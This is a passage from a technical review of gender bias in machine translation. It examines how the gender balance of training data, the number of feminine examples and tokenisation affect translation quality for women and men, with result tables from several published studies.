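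### Fewer examples of feminine forms

A model learns to write "Ärztin" mainly from sentences that contain the word. If feminine forms are rare, fewer training examples adjust the parts of the model that produce them.

Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a simplified case in which every word has its own parameter. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the average loss, so the size of a word's updates scales with its share of the data. At every step, a parameter's distance from its best value is multiplied by 1 − απ, where π is the word's share and α is a step size set by the developer. If the masculine word has 7/8 of the data, the feminine word has 1/8, and the step size is 0.1, then after 50 steps the masculine parameter has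 1% of its original error left and the feminine parameter has 53%.

This is probably not a major problem for current models, because developers normally train them with Adam, a method that rescales the updates. In the simplified version of Adam that Kunstner and colleagues analyse, the size of an update doesn't depend on how common the word is. When they trained a small version of GPT-2, gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency. Some of their other experiments used frequency ratios of 1,000 to 1, far larger than the gender ratios in translation corpora.

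Adam cannot make up for missing examples, however. The German part of OPUS-100 contains 1,351 uses of feminine occupation names, only about 34 per occupation. A model may fit those 34 sentences perfectly and still misuse the word in a new context, especially if it has to build the word from several fragments. Kunstner and colleagues measured how fast models fit their training data, not how well they translate new sentences.

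### Why imbalance does not have to produce a gap

An ideal model would translate feminine input correctly whatever the gender ratio in its training data, because it would learn the probability of each translation given the whole source sentence. If every sentence in which "she" refers to a doctor has a feminine translation, that translation's probability is 100%, whether such sentences make up 1% or 50% of the corpus. Label bias is an exception, because a model trained on wrongly masculine translations of such sentences will learn to reproduce them. Imbalance alone therefore need not cause a gender gap when the input states the person's gender.

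When a sentence gives no cue to a person's gender, however, an ideal model will reproduce the proportions in its training data. If seven out of eight translations of "the doctor" in such sentences are masculine, it will give the masculine form a probability of 87.5%. More data or a larger model would bring the estimate closer to 87.5%, not 50%. If the system always returns its most probable output, it will then use the masculine form every time it translates "the doctor" in such a sentence.

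The relevant ratio is that of masculine to feminine translations of ambiguous sentences. Adding thousands of sentences like "She is a doctor" would not change how an ideal model translates "the doctor" when nothing indicates the doctor's gender. It might change how a real model does, because real models learn associations that carry over from one kind of sentence to another. Balancing the number of women and men in the source text could therefore have less effect on masculine defaults than changing how the training translations treat people of unknown gender.

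### Does the ratio matter, or the number of examples?

A corpus with 100,000 feminine and 700,000 masculine sentences has the same ratio as one with 1,000 and 7,000, but it offers a hundred times as many examples of feminine language. Rolf and colleagues proposed a formula that separates a group's own examples from the total amount of data. Applied to feminine sentences, with simplified symbols, it is

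L_f ≈ a / n_f^r + b / n^s + c

where n_f is the number of feminine sentences, n is the total number of sentences, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate for each task. In translation, the whole corpus can teach a model vocabulary and word order, which the second term would reflect. Only feminine sentences teach it feminine endings, and the first term would cover these.

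The formula does not include the ratio of masculine to feminine sentences. Choubey and colleagues' English-French corpus is more skewed than their English-Italian one but has about a hundred times as many feminine sentences. If r is 1, as in Rolf and colleagues' simple linear example, and the constants are the same for both languages, the first term would be about a hundred times smaller for French.

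Under the formula, even developers who care only about average performance should usually give a small group more than its natural share of the training data, because the first few examples from a group help more than later ones. If feminine sentences were 1/8 of what a system has to translate, and both groups were equally hard to learn, their best share of the training data would be about 27%, again with r equal to 1.

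Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to results from five datasets, varying both the size of each group and the total amount of data. The influence of each differed widely between datasets. In a task with photographs of animals and vehicles, a group's performance depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group. In predicting book ratings, the total amount of data had more influence. Another task was to predict from census data whether men and women earned over $50,000. According to the fitted formula, the number of women in the training data had almost no effect on the errors for women. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact estimates, because quite different values can fit the same results.

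*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that larger models can make more errors on the group they handle worst, which the formula would not predict. The researchers trained models of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blonde people in the photographs were women, so a model could do fairly well by using gender as a shortcut, though it would do worse on blond men. The researchers gave extra weight to the smaller groups during training, which amounts to equalising the shares in the loss formula. The smallest model was wrong about 26% of the time on its worst group, while the largest models, which fitted every training photograph, were wrong over 60% of the time on theirs.

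Sagawa and colleagues argue that a very large model can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. It then makes no training errors, so giving the smaller groups extra weight has nothing to correct. Without the extra weight, models of all sizes did badly on the worst group. A large model has therefore not necessarily learned the right rule.

Removing data from the larger groups worked much better. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group to the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the photographs, and a large model's error on its worst group fell to 15%. The number of blond men had not changed, and according to Rolf and colleagues' formula, deleting other people's photographs could not have improved the results for blond men. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the ratio can matter separately from the number of examples, at least when a model can use an easy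 shortcut.

Later work suggests that the effect of balance varies too much for a general rule. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets in which a group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays worked equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A model for skin lesions was almost ten percentage points less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them. Whether a group was rare in the original training data did not predict how much it gained from a larger share of the fine-tuning data. The difference between the model's internal representations of the two groups before fine-tuning was a better predictor, and balance mattered more when that difference was larger.

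### What carries over to translation

All of these studies used classifiers or regression models, which make one prediction per example, and none tested translation. But translation shares the conditions that caused problems in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Feminine sentences are a minority in the corpora that Choubey and colleagues counted, and a model can often get the gender right from the occupation alone. The pronoun is more reliable, but it is harder to use when a sentence mentions two people.

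Translation differs from Sagawa and colleagues' simulations in two important ways. The researchers deliberately made the reliable feature much noisier than the shortcut, whereas a pronoun is very reliable once the model has worked out whom it refers to. The shortcut should therefore cause most of its errors in sentences where that is difficult. Their large models also memorised the entire training set. A translation model is less likely to do so because it sees tens of millions of sentences, each with several acceptable translations, although it could still memorise a small number of unusual feminine examples.

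Translation differs most from the tasks Rolf and Alloula studied in that gender changes the correct answer. A skin lesion is malignant or benign whatever the patient's age, so images of younger patients can teach a model about older ones. A sentence about a male doctor can't teach a model to write "la doctora", though it can teach the model to translate the rest of a similar sentence about a woman. Findings that a group's share of the training data hardly matters are therefore more likely to apply to overall translation quality than to the words that mark gender.

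### What the evidence should look like

Many experiments cannot separate these explanations because they change the ratio and the number of examples together. If a corpus has 70,000 masculine and 10,000 feminine sentences, balancing it at the same total size quadruples the feminine sentences to 40,000. Any improvement could come from the new ratio or from the extra examples. The table shows which changes would separate the two.

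| Change to the training data | If the ratio causes the gap | If a shortage of feminine examples causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove masculine sentences, keep all feminine ones | Feminine accuracy rises | Feminine accuracy stays the same or falls |
| Enlarge the corpus at the same ratio | The gap shrinks little | The gap shrinks |
| Add only feminine sentences | The gap shrinks | The gap shrinks |

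Experiments should report accuracy for each gender, because removing masculine sentences could also narrow the gap by making translations about men worse. The second row is the least decisive. A model trained on a larger corpus may also use pronouns better, and a strong enough cue will override a model's learned bias toward one gender.

If a prior is responsible, the gap should shrink as the gender cue gets stronger. It should be small when the sentence calls someone "my mother" and larger when the only evidence is a distant pronoun that could refer to either of two people. Balancing the prior should help most when the cue is weak. A shortage of feminine word forms would instead cause errors on rare words such as "Mechanikerin", even when the source makes clear that the mechanic is a woman.

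## How large is the quality gap between masculine and feminine input?

In most published tests, translation systems do better on masculine input than on feminine input. The size of the gap depends on the system, the languages and the measure, and in some recent tests there is no gap or systems do slightly better on feminine input.

### Commercial systems in 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues made the first large comparison when they introduced WinoMT, which they used to test four commercial systems on Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Ukrainian, Hebrew, Arabic and German. The table shows each system's lowest and highest results across these languages. Amazon's results exclude Ukrainian, which it did not offer.

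| System | Gender accuracy | Delta G |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 37.7% to 63.6% | 6.4 to 43.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | 36.8% to 74.1% | 0.0 to 48.3 |
| Amazon Translate | 39.7% to 62.4% | 10.3 to 38.5 |
| SYSTRAN | 28.9% to 48.6% | 20.5 to 49.4 |

Stanovsky and colleagues also tested two leading academic models, one for French and one for German. The French model had an accuracy of 49.4% and a Delta G of 2.6, and the German model had an accuracy of 52.5% and a Delta G of 7.3.

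These accuracies are very low. A system that translated every person as a man would score 47% on WinoMT, and 15 of the 31 commercial results are below that.

Some of the errors come from the scoring program, which can't always detect a word's gender. The masculine and feminine forms of "baker" are spelled the same in Hebrew, and French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel for both genders. Stanovsky and colleagues also list occupations that have only one form, such as "soldat" (soldier) in French.

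Microsoft's German system had the best result, with the highest accuracy and a Delta G of zero. But its Delta S was 30.2, so it still relied heavily on occupational stereotypes.

A second gender cue helped some systems. When Stanovsky and colleagues added "handsome" before each man's occupation and "pretty" before each woman's, Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. The pronoun in the original sentences already determined the gender, so the system had not made full use of it.

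### The same sentence about a man and a woman

In 2022, Currey and colleagues also used the counterfactual pairs in MT-GenEval to compare overall translation quality for masculine and feminine input. They tested three commercial systems, which they did not name. The table shows the quality gap in BLEU points.

| Target language | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 12.9 | 15.3 |
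| Portuguese | 12.3 | 13.2 |
| German | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Spanish | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| French | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Italian | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Hindi | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Arabic | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The average gap was 9.6 points, or about 11 points without Arabic. The three systems had similar gaps in each language, so the gap depended much more on the language than on the system.

It is not clear why Arabic was an exception. In the 2019 tests, Arabic had the largest Delta G of any language for all four commercial systems. The two results may not conflict, since the systems, sentences and measures were different, but they show that the gap on one measure doesn't reliably predict the gap on another.

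Currey and colleagues also tested the commercial systems on sentences in which a person's gender is clear only from the preceding text. Professional translators judged the gender correct in 50.5% to 61.3% of the translations, depending on the system and language. Half of the people were women, so guessing would be right about half the time. The systems evidently made little use of the preceding text.

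### Wrong gender or worse translation?

A BLEU gap could come from words with the wrong gender or from worse translation of the rest of the sentence. BLEU compares sequences of one to four words, so one wrong word in the middle of a 25-word sentence breaks ten matches with the reference: the word itself, two pairs, three sequences of three and four sequences of four. An otherwise perfect translation would score about 89 BLEU instead of 100.

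Many MT-GenEval sentences have several words that could go wrong in this way. *What the Harm?* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 4.6 gendered words per sentence in the Italian references for a sample of 250. A system that translates a woman as a man could therefore lose many matches with the reference even if it translated everything else correctly. The loss per word is smaller in practice because translations already differ from the reference in other places. Even so, wrong gender marking could plausibly explain much of a 10-point gap.

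Currey and colleagues ran a small check to see whether words other than the gendered ones were also translated worse. One native speaker compared the masculine and feminine versions of the German translations with the most extreme BLEU differences in each direction. The sample was 50 sentences, but it is unclear whether that is the total or the number for each direction. In most cases, the speaker found real quality differences in parts of the sentence unrelated to gender. These differences were much larger where the masculine version had the higher score.

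Only one reader checked the sentences, which were chosen for their extreme scores, so we can't tell how much of the German gap of 12 to 13 points came from such errors.

The mistranslated German sentence about wanting one's mother back came from a model that Currey and colleagues had trained themselves, not from a commercial system. They had used extra data meant to improve its handling of gender and context. The model's version about a father was better but still left out "back".

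Translation into Basque is a cleaner test because Basque has no grammatical gender and its personal pronouns are neutral, so a system has few opportunities to mark the wrong gender. A large gap would have to come mostly from worse translation of other words.

*Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez, 2026) tests 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, on translation into Basque. Each system translated a masculine and a feminine version of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences from an extended version of the FLORES test set. The paper scores the translations with chrF++, which measures character and word overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

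The gaps were tiny. For translation from Spanish, none was larger than half a point, and the only statistically significant one was for Batua, a Basque service, which scored 0.43 points higher on masculine input. For translation from English, 13 of the 15 systems scored higher on feminine input, and the difference was significant for two of them, Claude Sonnet 4 (1.1 points) and Meta's NLLB-200 (1.5 points). GPT-5 scored less than half a point higher on feminine input from both languages.

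Even the significant results may be due to chance. Murillo and colleagues compared the versions on two measures, for a total of 60 tests across the systems and languages. Five reached the 5% significance level, but about three would be expected to do so even if no system had a gap.

The study did find that three systems did relatively better on Spanish sentences that used a masculine plural for people in general, such as "los parisinos" for Parisians, than on feminine versions such as "las parisinas". A feminine plural is a less common way to refer to a whole population, so the systems may have had trouble with the unusual wording as well as with gender.

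The Basque results suggest that these systems translate the rest of a sentence about equally well for women and men. We can't tell for certain from these results what happened in the older German translations, because those came from different systems and had to mark gender.

### The work of correcting a translation

It is hard to tell from a BLEU score how much a gap matters to someone who needs a correct translation, so Savoldi and colleagues measured the work of correcting Google Translate's output. Their 88 participants included professional translators working into Italian, Spanish and German, and Italian high-school students. In each of six conditions, they edited translations of 250 English sentences, with one person editing each translation to refer to women and another editing it to refer to men.

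On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes per set and the masculine versions took 1 hour 8 minutes. The feminine versions needed 12.7 edits per 100 words, compared with 4.0 for the masculine ones. (The paper describes this as four times as many edits, but these averages give a ratio of about three.)

Most of this difference comes from ambiguous input. In five of the six conditions, the English did not reveal the person's gender, so Google Translate could not determine which form was wanted. It usually produced the masculine, and participants who needed the feminine had to change it. The extra work is a real burden for women, but it does not mean that the system mistranslated the source.

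The remaining condition used English-Italian sentences from MT-GenEval that did state the gender. The gap was smaller but still substantial:

| English-Italian sentences | Feminine versions | Masculine versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gender: editing time | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min |
| Clear gender: edits per 100 words | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Ambiguous gender: editing time | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min |
| Ambiguous gender: edits per 100 words | 16.5 | 5.5 |

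When the input made the gender clear, correcting the feminine versions took 36% more time and 58% more edits than correcting the masculine ones. Both rows for ambiguous input are for professionals working on Wikipedia sentences. The students edited those sentences faster because they corrected little besides gender, but they still took 98 minutes longer on the feminine versions than on the masculine ones. The professionals took 101 minutes longer, so nearly all of their extra time probably came from fixing gender.

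Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a client would pay for the Italian corrections, using a common pricing method in which the price depends on the amount of editing. On their scale, a translator receives 35% of the full rate of €0.09 per word for texts that need fewer than 10 edits per 100 words, and 40% for 10 to 20 edits. The three Italian sets needed an average of 10.9 edits per 100 words for women and 4.6 for men. A text of 5,629 words would therefore cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine.

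That 14% difference depends on where the threshold falls. For the sentences with clear gender, both versions needed fewer than 10 edits, so they would cost the same. Some translators are instead paid by the length of the source text, so the client pays the same for either gender and the translator does the extra work without pay.

The BLEU gap between the feminine and masculine versions of a sentence correlated only weakly with the difference in editing effort (about 0.2 in magnitude). A system with a small BLEU gap could still create a lot of extra work for women.

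### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies have tested language models alongside conventional translation systems. Three used input with clear gender and target languages that mark gender.

Kappl (2025), in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, adapted WinoMT to German and tested translation into seven languages. The German test set, WinoMTDE, has 144 sentences about women and 144 about men. These sentences mark gender much more clearly than the English ones. In a sentence about a manager who fires a cleaner, for example, both the article and the ending of "die Managerin" show that the manager is a woman, as does the pronoun "sie".

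*FairTranslate* (Jourdan, Chevalier and Favre, 2025) tested four open language models on translating English sentences about occupations into French. Language models helped write the sentences, and people checked them. The third study, *ConGA*, used sentences from TED talks and had a linguist label the gender of each person in the English sentences and their Italian translations.

| Translation | System | Measure | Masculine minus feminine |
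|---|---|---|---|
| German to seven languages | Microsoft Translator | Delta G | 16.0 |
| German to seven languages | Google Translate | Delta G | 15.2 |
| German to seven languages | SYSTRAN | Delta G | 14.2 |
| German to seven languages | Amazon Translate | Delta G | 13.7 |
| German to five languages | DeepL | Delta G | 9.3 |
| German to seven languages | GPT-4o-mini | Delta G | 2.6 |
| English to French | Llama 3.3 70B | BLEU | 4.2 |
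| English to French | Gemma 2 2B | BLEU | 2.4 |
| English to French | Llama 3.1 8B | BLEU | 2.1 |
| English to French | Mistral 7B | BLEU | 1.5 |
| English to Italian | mBART | Recall | 16.4 |
| English to Italian | TowerInstruct | Recall | 13.2 |

The Delta G figures are averages across target languages. The French results exclude ambiguous sentences and those where the gender becomes clear only later in a long passage. Figures from different measures are not comparable.

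GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had by far the smallest average gap in Kappl's tests and the highest accuracy in every language. In Spanish, it gave 95.8% of people the correct gender. Its Delta G for Hebrew was −1.5, but with 144 sentences for each gender, a gap of that size is far too small to be good evidence that the model works better for women.

The averages also hide large differences between languages. SYSTRAN's Delta G was only 0.1 for Spanish but 27.4 for Ukrainian. Google Translate's was 26.2 for Italian, even though the German source text clearly marked the person's gender.

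Google's average gap was still well below its 2019 level. Across the same seven target languages, its Delta G averaged 15.2 from German, compared with 27.8 from English in 2019. The system may have improved over those six years, or the German cues may have been easier to use. WinoMT also includes neutral sentences, which distort Delta G, while WinoMTDE doesn't. The comparison doesn't show how much each of these factors contributed to the difference.

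A model can translate better overall and still have a larger gap between genders. Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model that Jourdan and colleagues tested, had the highest BLEU scores for both genders (57.2 for men and 53.1 for women) but also the largest gap. Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same for both on the longer passages (51.1 for men and 51.0 for women). Gendered words make up a smaller share of those passages, so mistranslating them has less effect on BLEU.

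For occupations held mostly by women, the same model instead scored higher on feminine versions (43.2) than on masculine ones (42.6), although this comparison includes ambiguous sentences. The other three models still scored higher on the masculine versions.

*ConGA* shows that the size of the gap depends on the measure. TowerInstruct's recall was 48.6% for men and 35.4% for women. These figures are low partly because Italian often omits pronouns and has many adjectives with a single form for both genders, so the translation may not mark a person's gender at all. When TowerInstruct did mark gender, it was rarely wrong. It gave eight women masculine forms and no men feminine forms. The older mBART made the first error 25 times and the second twice.

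Yet F1 was slightly higher for women than for men in both systems (41.3 versus 38.3 for TowerInstruct). This is because the systems usually made people of unknown gender masculine, which distorts F1 in the same way that neutral sentences distort Delta G on WinoMT.

The choice of test sentences matters too, since Manna and colleagues found an accuracy gap of 21 percentage points for TowerInstruct on WinoMT.

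### Masculine defaults in newer models

The evidence that systems default to masculine forms when gender is ambiguous is more consistent. Murillo and colleagues tested systems on translating 1,827 Basque sentences about people of unstated gender into Spanish and French. Every system favoured masculine forms, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025.

The most extreme case was "housekeeper". In the Basque Country, 96.5% of housekeepers are women, but the systems used masculine forms about 24 times as often as the employment figures would predict, which implies they used them roughly 85% of the time. "Nurse" was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated as feminine.

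*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) found a similar pattern in translation from genderless languages such as Persian and Finnish. In sentences about leadership and professional success, GPT-4 and Google Translate used male pronouns four to six times as often as female ones. Because gender is ambiguous in the input, these results measure a preference for male pronouns rather than a difference in translation quality.

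The Basque tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 don't measure how often these models write "el doctor" when the English has made clear that the doctor is a woman, which is the case that matters most here. They measure quality in a language that doesn't mark gender, and the models' defaults when the source gives no gender. The small gap for GPT-4o-mini can't be assumed to hold for these models, or for any released since, because models tested on the same sentences have differed widely.

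### What could explain a gap

All these comparisons tested finished systems, and none varied the training data. Stanovsky and colleagues wrote that the better results for men "may stem from these being more frequent in the training set", but they did not test this. Kappl blames model architectures and training data for the remaining bias, and suggests future work should examine systems where both are known.

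Researchers cannot infer the cause of a gap from its size alone, because a masculine prior, a shortage of feminine word forms and scoring errors could all contribute to it.

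## Does changing the gender balance of training text change the gap?

Adding feminine sentences to a system's training data generally makes it more accurate for women, and adding masculine sentences makes it less accurate for women. The effect is large in some languages and barely detectable in others. A corpus with nearly equal numbers of sentences about men and women can still produce a large gap. The number and kind of feminine examples seem to matter more than the overall ratio. The main experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used encoder-decoder models.

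### Moving the balance in both directions

Choubey and colleagues ran the most informative experiment, because they shifted the balance towards women in some models and towards men in others. For each of five target languages, they first trained a baseline system on ordinary sentence pairs. They then produced extra data in four steps:

1. They selected English news sentences that mention people of only one gender, using the same rule with which they had counted masculine and feminine sentences in the training data.
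2. They translated these sentences with the baseline system.
3. They ran a program that identifies the grammatical gender of each word in the translation. They discarded feminine sentences whose translation contained any masculine word, and masculine sentences whose translation contained any feminine word.
4. They cut the masculine set to the size of the feminine one, added one or both sets to the original corpus and trained a new model from scratch.

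The third step, a filter, kept many of the baseline system's mistakes out of the new data. In one German translation, a passenger who had used "her phone" on a flight became a man. The filter was strict because it checked nouns for things as well as people. It rejected a correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows" because "Anteil", the German word for "share", is masculine. In a sample of feminine sentences translated into German, 92% had the right gender, but only 6% passed the filter, and none of the wrong translations passed.

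As a control, Choubey and colleagues trained another model with randomly chosen news sentences, which they translated but did not filter. This set was as large as the masculine and feminine sets combined. The table shows Delta R, the difference in recall between masculine and feminine input, on WinoMT.

| Data added | German | French | Hebrew | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 18.8 | 13.3 | 30.9 | 50.9 | 46.6 |
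| Random | 13.0 | 15.0 | 31.9 | 55.9 | 45.0 |
| Masculine | 22.0 | 25.0 | 34.7 | 65.0 | 50.9 |
| Masculine and feminine | −0.3 | 10.2 | 31.6 | 41.3 | 47.8 |
| Feminine | −1.0 | 5.6 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 43.0 |

In every language, masculine data widened the gap and feminine data narrowed it. (The paper gives the reductions as 3.6 to 19.8 points, but the reduction for Italian was 26.3 points.) This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of finished systems, because the models for each language differed only in the data added and the length of training.

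Some of the changes are too small to be convincing. Random data, which was not selected by gender, lowered the German Delta R by 5.8 points, so a change of that size can have other causes. The reductions from feminine data in Hebrew (5.8) and Russian (3.6) are no larger.

Delta R also doesn't reveal whether women gained or men lost. We can estimate recall for each gender from a model's accuracy and Delta R if we assume that all of WinoMT's neutral sentences counted as errors. These are the averages across the five languages:

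| Data added | Recall on masculine input | Recall on feminine input |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| Random | 72.2% | 40.0% |
| Masculine | 76.0% | 36.5% |
| Masculine and feminine | 75.7% | 49.6% |
| Feminine | 70.8% | 51.4% |

Feminine data therefore narrowed the gap mainly by improving translations about women. Random data had almost no effect on either average, so the improvement did not come simply from training on more text.

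General translation quality hardly changed. None of the models with gender-selected data scored more than 0.3 BLEU points below its baseline.

The improvement also appeared in natural language. On the sentences in MuST-SHE whose words reveal a person's gender, adding both sets raised the Italian system's accuracy from 32.5% to 41.9% for women and from 58.8% to 61.6% for men. In French, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 60.9% for women but fell from 68.0% to 66.8% for men.

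Fluent speakers also checked 100 WinoMT translations from the baseline and from the model with both sets. In their judgment, accuracy rose from 79% to 93% in German and from 50% to 65% in Italian, but barely changed in Russian (80% and 79%). The automatic score for the same Russian baseline was only 34%. The speakers accepted translations that could refer to either gender, but these made up at most 11% of any sample, too few to explain the difference. The large Russian gap in the tables may therefore be partly an error in the automatic scoring.

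### The ratio or the number of feminine sentences?

Two comparisons in Choubey and colleagues' experiment help separate the effect of the gender ratio from the effect of the number of feminine sentences.

The model trained on only the feminine set saw the same feminine sentences as the model trained on both sets, but not the extra masculine ones. Its average recall was about 2 points higher for women and about 5 points lower for men. The gain for women was substantial only in Italian (about 6 points). In this comparison, raising the share of feminine sentences narrowed the gap mostly by making translations about men worse.

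The ratio still had some effect. Adding only masculine sentences to the original corpus left the number of feminine examples unchanged, but estimated recall for women fell in all five languages, by 0.5 to 7 points. A shortage of feminine examples can't explain that loss, but a stronger masculine prior would produce it.

The feminine set was large enough to reverse the gender balance in some corpora. Choubey and colleagues do not report the new ratios, but we can calculate them from the dataset sizes, counting only sentences that meet their selection rule.

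| Data added | German ratio (masculine : feminine) | German Delta R | Russian ratio (masculine : feminine) | Russian Delta R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 18.6 : 1 | 22.0 | 27.8 : 1 | 50.9 |
| None (baseline) | 6.9 : 1 | 18.8 | 4.8 : 1 | 46.6 |
| Masculine and feminine | 1.5 : 1 | −0.3 | 1.2 : 1 | 47.8 |
| Feminine | 0.5 : 1 | −1.0 | 0.2 : 1 | 43.0 |

In German, the gap disappeared once there were similar numbers of feminine and masculine sentences, and raising the feminine share of these sentences further, from about 41% to 65%, had little effect. In Russian, the system still worked better for men even after feminine sentences outnumbered masculine ones by five to one. The same was true in Hebrew, with 3.7 feminine sentences for every masculine one and a Delta R of 25.1.

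One likely reason is label bias in the sentences that belonged to neither group. These made up more than 90% of each original corpus, and the experiment left them unchanged. The amount of training data may matter too. The Hebrew corpus has only 180,000 sentence pairs, and a weak model may have trouble identifying whom a pronoun refers to.

Comparing the five baselines, which Choubey and colleagues did not do, also suggests that the ratio alone is a poor predictor. The number of feminine sentences below is their percentage multiplied by the size of each corpus.

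| Target language | Masculine sentences per feminine one | Feminine sentences | Delta R |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3.4 | 321,000 | 13.3 |
| German | 6.9 | 36,000 | 18.8 |
| Hebrew | 2.6 | 3,400 | 30.9 |
| Russian | 4.8 | 8,000 | 46.6 |
| Italian | 2.6 | 3,100 | 50.9 |

German has the most skewed corpus but the second-smallest gap, while Italian has one of the least skewed and the largest gap. Ranking the languages by their number of feminine sentences nearly matches their ranking by gap, with only Hebrew and Russian swapped. But there are only five languages, and ranking them by total corpus size gives exactly the same order as ranking them by feminine sentences. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of too few feminine examples from that of too little training data overall, or from differences between the languages themselves.

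A system trained on almost as many feminine as masculine sentences can still have a large gap. Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, trained baseline systems to translate from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew. They counted training sentences with words such as "he", "she", "man" and "woman", and found 1.1 masculine sentences for every feminine one in the Spanish data, which came from United Nations documents, compared with 2.4 for German and 1.8 for Hebrew. Yet the Spanish system had by far the largest Delta G (36.7, against 18.6 for German and 15.1 for Hebrew) and produced more than six masculine translations on WinoMT for every feminine one.

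The Spanish system was trained on roughly half a million feminine sentences, but many of them contained phrases such as "empower women" and "violence against women", which don't help a system learn to translate "the engineer" when the engineer is a woman. The Hebrew system had only a few thousand feminine sentences, though Saunders and Byrne initialised it with their trained German model.

### How often a model has seen each word

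If the kind of feminine example matters, a system should do better on the feminine words that appear more often in its training data. Eluz and colleagues tested this with the 40 occupations they had counted in OPUS-100. They used OPUS-MT models for German, Spanish and Hebrew, and calculated an F1 score for each masculine and feminine word, such as "Arzt" and "Ärztin".

The researchers also studied how models split words into tokens. Models often keep a common word as a single token but split a rare one into several. The researchers found that feminine occupation names usually have more tokens than masculine ones, and forms that go against stereotypes have more than stereotypical ones. Each extra token is another chance for an error, so the splitting itself could harm translations about women.

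Once Eluz and colleagues took word frequency into account, they could not detect a relationship between the number of tokens and accuracy (p-values of 0.39 to 0.78). Without that adjustment, the more extra tokens an anti-stereotypical form had, the worse the model tended to do on it relative to the stereotypical form, with correlations of about 0.4 in magnitude in all three languages. But words with many tokens are also rare in the training data, and frequency was significantly related to both accuracy and the number of tokens in every language.

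A test on a few dozen word pairs could easily miss a modest effect of splitting. As Eluz and colleagues acknowledge, the word counts also come from a sample of the text collection used to train the models, not the exact training data. Still, later work has not found a way of splitting words that solves the problem. *Unmasking Biases* (Mash, Escolano and colleagues, 2024) compared four splitting methods for English-Catalan translation and found a preference for masculine forms with all of them.

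How often a form appears in the training data does not determine whether a model uses it, either. Conti and colleagues found that even in the Conformers, the speech translation models that did worst on feminine words, 84% to 89% of the feminine forms produced were rarer in the training data than their masculine counterparts.

The correlation with frequency does not prove that frequency causes the errors, so Eluz and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on equal numbers of sentences of the form "He is the doctor" and "She is the doctor". They adjusted only the embedding layer, which stores a list of numbers for each token. In a second version, they first added all the occupation names to the vocabulary as single tokens.

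| Target language and model | Accuracy | Delta G | Delta S | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, original | 62.2 | 9.6 | 12.5 | 31.4 |
| German, balanced sentences | 67.1 | −2.9 | 21.5 | 31.3 |
| German, balanced sentences and new tokens | 67.8 | 1.1 | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Spanish, original | 56.3 | 16.4 | 16.7 | 42.8 |
| Spanish, balanced sentences | 58.9 | 10.9 | 20.0 | 42.0 |
| Spanish, balanced sentences and new tokens | 58.0 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 38.3 |
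| Hebrew, original | 52.1 | 12.3 | 40.4 | 36.0 |
| Hebrew, balanced sentences | 54.0 | 7.8 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| Hebrew, balanced sentences and new tokens | 52.4 | 10.4 | 40.7 | 35.1 |

Training on gender-balanced sentences reduced the difference between masculine and feminine F1 in all three languages and lowered BLEU only slightly. Adding new tokens lowered BLEU by up to 4.5 points compared with the original model and brought no consistent benefit. These results support the researchers' conclusion that the training data matter more than how words are split into tokens.

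However, accuracy improved by only 2 to 5 points. The fine-tuning sentences also used the occupations that appear in WinoMT, so the models were trained on the same occupation words they were tested on.

### Fine-tuning on a few hundred balanced sentences

Saunders and Byrne achieved much larger gains with a similar approach. They wrote 388 sentences, two for each of 194 occupations, such as "The engineer finished her work" and "The engineer finished his work." They then fine-tuned their whole baseline models on translations of these sentences.

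They compared this tiny set with a much larger one built from the training data. They took sentences with gendered English words and added a copy of each with the genders swapped, so that "he" became "she". A baseline system translated the swapped sentences. As a control, they also fine-tuned on the original gendered sentences alone. The table shows accuracy on WinoMT, with Delta G in brackets.

| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
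|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1 (18.6) | 49.6 (36.7) | 51.3 (15.1) |
| Original gendered sentences | 60.7 (15.9) | 53.0 (24.3) | 53.6 (12.2) |
| Original and swapped sentences | 64.0 (12.6) | 52.8 (26.2) | 48.3 (20.8) |
| 388 occupation sentences | 78.3 (−0.7) | 68.6 (5.2) | 65.7 (−3.3) |
| 388 sentences without WinoMT occupations | 71.2 (3.9) | 64.1 (9.5) | 56.5 (−6.2) |

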